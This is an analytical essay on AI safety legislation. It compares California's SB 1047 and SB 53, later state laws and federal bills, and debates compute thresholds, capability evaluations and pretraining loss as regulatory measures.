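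That distinction works for the national security argument, because fake videos are rarely a matter for defence agencies, but not for the argument about a patchwork of state laws. A company that has to build marking into its image generator for California will probably do so for everyone, and each state could write its own marking rules as easily as its own safety rules. OpenAI's support for AB 3211, which never became law, therefore suggests that the burden of state-by-state regulation was not the deciding factor for the company.

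Business groups also made the federal argument. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that it was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

### SB 53 and the state laws that followed

After the veto in September 2024, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Kwon had cited as evidence of federal progress. California acted again before Congress did, when Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law has been in force since January 2026.

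| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage |
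| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
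| Customer checks at computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 keeps most of SB 1047's transparency requirements but drops nearly all of its rules on how careful a company must be. A large developer must publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, much as Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. But a developer that faithfully follows a poor plan probably doesn't violate SB 53. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, the maximum fine for a first violation falls from $15 million to $1 million. Wiener predicted that outside audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

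Other states copied the new law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in late 2025. The state rewrote it in 2026 to match SB 53 more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Those duties include a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

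Law firms disagree about whether the three state laws are a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) uses that word, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". The texts support Crowell & Moring's view, since all three use the same compute and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2026) also found them very similar apart from the audits. A developer still has to deal with three state authorities and some different deadlines, but this is far from the conflicting rules that opponents feared in 2024. However, the states converged on a much weaker law than SB 1047. Nobody knows whether they would have copied a duty of reasonable care, or whether their courts would have agreed on what it meant.

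OpenAI changed its position. It and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could also lead by "advancing aligned frameworks". The Illinois law covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are the risks Kwon had not wanted state agencies to handle. OpenAI still dislikes inconsistent state laws, but it no longer treats national security as a reason for states not to regulate.

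Audits do not settle the old argument about standards. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, pointed out that an auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

### Congress since 2024

For a while, Congress came closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing a federal law to replace them. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In a letter published by the California Attorney General's office, state privacy regulators objected that the moratorium could take away rights that millions of people already had. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order tying states' broadband funding to their AI laws. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed'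 approach to AI preemption* (2026), Wiener called such efforts "ham-handed" because they were broad enough to cover laws against deepfake pornography.

The White House did not offer a federal alternative either. It shelved a planned executive order on AI in May 2026, the same week Illinois passed its bill, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #170*.

Serious federal bills appeared in the summer of 2026. In June, Obernolte, whose task force Pelosi had cited two years before, and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of criticism, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version with narrower preemption. The act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report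 serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

Representative Scott Peters, one of the eight who had written to Newsom against SB 1047, asked for federal action in 2024. He later backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", in a statement on Capitol Releases. Lori Trahan's office gathered reactions to the act, naturally favourable ones, in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere, but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also praised it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready; otherwise, developers might be subject to neither for a time.

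By September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill, which would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) bases these details on a Reuters report, and the senators had not yet published a text. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge before stopping a release, so the state bill's opponents may end up with a stricter law than the one they defeated. The federal bill would also override state AI laws.

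By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of this. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could produce a federal standard, but they don't expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws. California, New York and Illinois already let developers comply through a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, though Illinois will accept one only if its audits are at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires.

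## Whether the evidence and the compute threshold justified a law

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo also objected to SB 1047 on grounds that would have applied equally to a federal bill. They did not think anyone had shown that the danger was serious enough, or the tests reliable enough, to support such a law. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They said developers would have to comply using standards and evaluations that were "significantly underdeveloped", in a field whose researchers still disagreed about definitions. They also complained that the bill put "speculative misuse" ahead of existing harms such as scams and fake pornography.

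One of their examples was weaker than they thought. They wrote in a footnote that statistical analysis had "debunked" reports of emergent abilities in language models. The paper they cited argues that sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score their tests, and that the underlying improvement is gradual. This is a reason to expect fewer surprises, but it doesn't suggest that models will stop improving.

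Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible, since even perfect instructions are useless without materials, but a government can control materials and also require care from developers. Physical controls also do nothing about two of the bill's four kinds of critical harm, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting on its own, which may require only a computer.

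Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, though they could not see who would pay for CalCompute, and they called the new public reporting requirements a positive change. That narrows the disagreement considerably. Immature testing was a good objection to the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, because the developer would have to judge that risk with tests nobody fully trusted. Lofgren and Eshoo did not use it to object to disclosure, and it would have been a poor objection, because if nobody can yet measure the risk well, making developers publish their plans and test results is one way to learn more about it.

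### The case from the bill's supporters

On 7 August, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders about the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation", pointing out that it had no licensing system and let companies assess their own risks. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but thought the dangers "probable and significant enough" to require testing and believed some could arrive within years.

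They offered no measurements, so a legislator had to take their judgment on trust. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company pays for audits and paperwork whether or not the danger is real. Mowshowitz made a better argument, that the cost would be small. A thinly traded prediction market gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the compute bill for the cheapest covered model. That figure leaves out staff time and any delay to a release.

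The professors wrote the letter a week before the Appropriations Committee lowered the standard of care and restricted the fines. If their phrase "bare minimum" is taken literally, the bill that reached the floor fell short of it.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, gave evidence about the company's conduct in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), dated 23 August. They wrote that it had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, had suffered a major security breach while claiming strict controls, and had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity worth millions if they ever criticised it. They wrote that these incidents had caused no catastrophe only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built".

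On that last point they agreed with Lofgren and Eshoo. Nobody in this exchange argued that an existing model could cause mass casualties. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that a company that broke its own rules when little was at stake would probably break them when more was. They were former insiders with a grievance, so they were not neutral. Still, their examples are good evidence for published safety plans and whistleblower protection, though weaker evidence about how soon dangerous models would arrive.

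Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, endorsed the bill on 26 August. He wrote that it was "a tough call" and that California should "probably" pass it, adding that he had favoured AI regulation for more than 20 years. Some opponents suspected him of trying to hurt a state he had left, although xAI was still in California. His support added no new evidence, but it made it harder to describe the bill's supporters as people who disliked technology.

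### What the tests showed, and what happened to them

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had just published results for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. It gave the model simple agent software and set it 77 tasks from 30 families, including programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. The tasks take people from a few minutes to several hours. In the summary that Mowshowitz reprinted, METR reported that GPT-4o did about as well as people given 30 minutes per task, with "large error bars". GPT-4o did slightly worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

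METR's staff then reviewed about 150 of the failures. Sometimes the model had abruptly given up, produced nonsense, or reached a conclusion that its own reasoning did not support. The staff judged that general improvements, such as further training or better agent software, could plausibly fix around half of the failures. In a small experiment, they manually removed the unsupported conclusions from ten failed attempts, and four of the ten then succeeded.

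Ten selected attempts are too few to support a percentage. Still, the experiment illustrates how a test at release can understate what people will later get the same model to do, which is why the bill required developers to plan for modifications by others. A model that matches a person given half an hour is far from being able to cause mass casualties, so Lofgren and Eshoo were right about the models of August 2024.

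METR has since become known for estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could measure. The 30-minute comparison measured something different, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the time-horizon benchmark as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models do too well on it to be told apart. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

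Most tests also limit how much computing an agent may use before it has to stop. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that modest limits had understated what models could do on cyber tasks. So testing is still immature, as Lofgren and Eshoo said it was. But in these examples the tests made models look weaker than they were, which is a problem for anyone who wanted to wait until the tests showed a danger.

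That week Mowshowitz wrote one line about Cybench, a new set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. By October 2026, the research group Epoch AI had its own index of this kind of skill. Its *Data Insights* reported that the best open model matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI also reported that American adults were no more likely to face a cyber incident than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. Everyday incidents are a poor guide to rare disasters, but the finding gives some support to Lofgren and Eshoo, since greater ability had not automatically led to more harm.

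### The forecast and the missing models

Epoch AI also forecast in August 2024 that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 2×10^29 operations, 2,000 times the bill's threshold. It expected electric power and chip manufacturing to be the main limits. Mowshowitz noted that this would be about as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-2, and thought that, with better algorithms, it might be enough to produce AI as generally capable as people.

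It is too early to judge that forecast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of the size of the largest training runs are mostly guesses. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that the next large Claude model, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5×10^27 operations. From there, training runs would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to reach the forecast by the end of 2030. Developers could sustain that growth for a while by putting a larger share of their chips into one run, but the forecast now looks ambitious.

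In August 2024 it was unclear why nobody had passed even 10^26 operations in training a model. Dan Hendrycks thought Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was rationing chips to OpenAI and supplying OpenAI's rivals first, because each new competitor was worth several billion dollars in revenue. "NVIDIA gave us an AI pause," he wrote. Mowshowitz agreed that Nvidia was clearly charging less than customers would pay and choosing among them for reasons other than price. The theory would explain why several companies had models of such similar strength. Mowshowitz still found the similarity suspicious, but he also suggested that a new generation of models simply takes time, as the last one had taken three years.

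Neither of them had evidence about Nvidia's motives. More importantly for the bill, models kept improving during the pause in compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, four months before Hendrycks's comment. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Hendrycks, and in effect the bill, had treated 10^26 operations as the mark of the next generation.

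### Why the bill counted operations and dollars

The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's executive order on AI (Gibson Dunn, *Regulating the Future*, 2024), and Wiener's first version of the bill used it too. A later draft added "equivalent capability", meaning whatever that much compute would have achieved in 2024, and Mowshowitz recalls that everyone hated it. The next proposal would have let the planned Frontier Model Division adjust the number. Some critics predicted that the division would never raise the threshold, and others that it would lower it. The $100 million minimum, which no official could reduce, was a response to both concerns.

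Lofgren's side called the thresholds "arbitrary" and "not backed in science". Mowshowitz conceded that the numbers were round guesses but compared them to a speed limit, which needs a number even though nobody thinks that 54 miles per hour is safe and 56 is not. This comparison addresses the complaint about the exact figure, but not the more serious complaint that compute might be the wrong thing to measure, since it may not increase risk as reliably as speed makes crashes worse.

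Mowshowitz defended the compute threshold as only a filter. Training a very large model is expensive, and he argued that a model that cost little was unlikely to be dangerous, so the threshold spared small developers from testing at all. A developer above it then had to examine what its model could do. Mowshowitz did not want the law to start from a benchmark score, because a benchmark might measure the wrong thing and a developer could easily make its model fail on purpose. Compute was also more practical because the duties on security and shutdown began before training, when a developer can estimate its compute but has no finished model to test.

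If the bill's thresholds cover a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests and an audit. If they miss a dangerous one, none of the bill's main duties apply. Opponents in 2024 worried mostly about covering harmless models, and the bill's authors fixed the dollar threshold to reassure them.

### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he faulted this one for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

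The last of these points applies poorly to the bill. Rules about use work when the user is a hospital or a bank, but someone planning a biological attack will not comply with them, so the developer may be the only party a law can usefully reach. Newsom's message sided with the bill's opponents, but its reasoning conflicted with their months of requests for assurances that the bill would never cover smaller models. He did not say what threshold he would have accepted. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

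On the weakness of size as a measure, though, he had a point, and it looks better now than it did then.

### The two-part test and the models of 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Algorithmic progress had driven most of the improvement. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

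SB 1047 would not have covered those models, because a model that failed the compute test was outside the act whatever it cost. Fine-tuning offered no other way in, because the bill's second route started from a model that was already covered. Some invented examples show which limit would have done the work:

| Operations | Price per 10^18 | Cost | Over 10^26? | Over $100 million? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
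| 8×10^25 | $1.50 | $120 million | No | Yes | No |
| 8×10^25 | $0.75 | $60 million | No | No | No |
| 1.2×10^26 | $0.75 | $90 million | Yes | No | No |
| 3×10^26 | $0.75 | $225 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The compute limit alone keeps out the first model, and the dollar limit alone keeps out the third.

Mowshowitz had expected the third case to be the usual one. He was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, so the dollar limit would determine which models the bill covered. He may well have been right about prices, but he expected frontier models to grow past 10^26 operations as compute became cheaper, and many of Anthropic's never reached that level. His guide did mention that some people who found the bill too weak worried that falling prices and better algorithms might leave the thresholds too high, but he replied only that it was still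 a good bill.

The act might still have covered Anthropic's largest models. Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, and cost enough, Anthropic would have needed an SSP and a yearly audit for them, but not for strong models just below them. This supports only half of Newsom's prediction, because the models under the threshold were general models from a leading developer rather than the small, specialised ones he had in mind.

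Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had already fallen outside the rules because of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That claim makes the company look good, but the proposal would also add to its obligations.

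Lowering the compute threshold might have achieved nothing under SB 1047. The Government Operations Agency could have cut it to 10^25 operations from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would still have applied, so the change would have covered more models only if compute cost more than a dollar per 10^18 operations. Critics had insisted on a minimum that no official could lower, and once models became cheaper to train, it would have excluded some that met the lower compute threshold.

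### Whether anything better was available

In 2024, Mowshowitz knew of no good alternative to compute. A candidate emerged in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed pretraining loss as one useful measure and quoted a METR staff member who thought it much better than compute alone because it captures gains in efficiency.

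Kaplan was less sure, because the measure misses whatever a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of overall ability, 149 against 137, as 机器之心 reports. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

Kaplan also answered the old worry about cheating. A developer can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't choose models by pretraining loss. To look worse on a broad index of finished abilities, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching a lie. This weakens Mowshowitz's 2024 argument against capability thresholds, at least for a broad index, but such an index doesn't help with duties that begin before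 training, when there is no model to score. Kaplan's own proposal combines several measures and puts independent evaluators inside the companies. That requires somebody to exercise judgment, and in 2024 the bill's critics had fought hardest against giving that job to the state.
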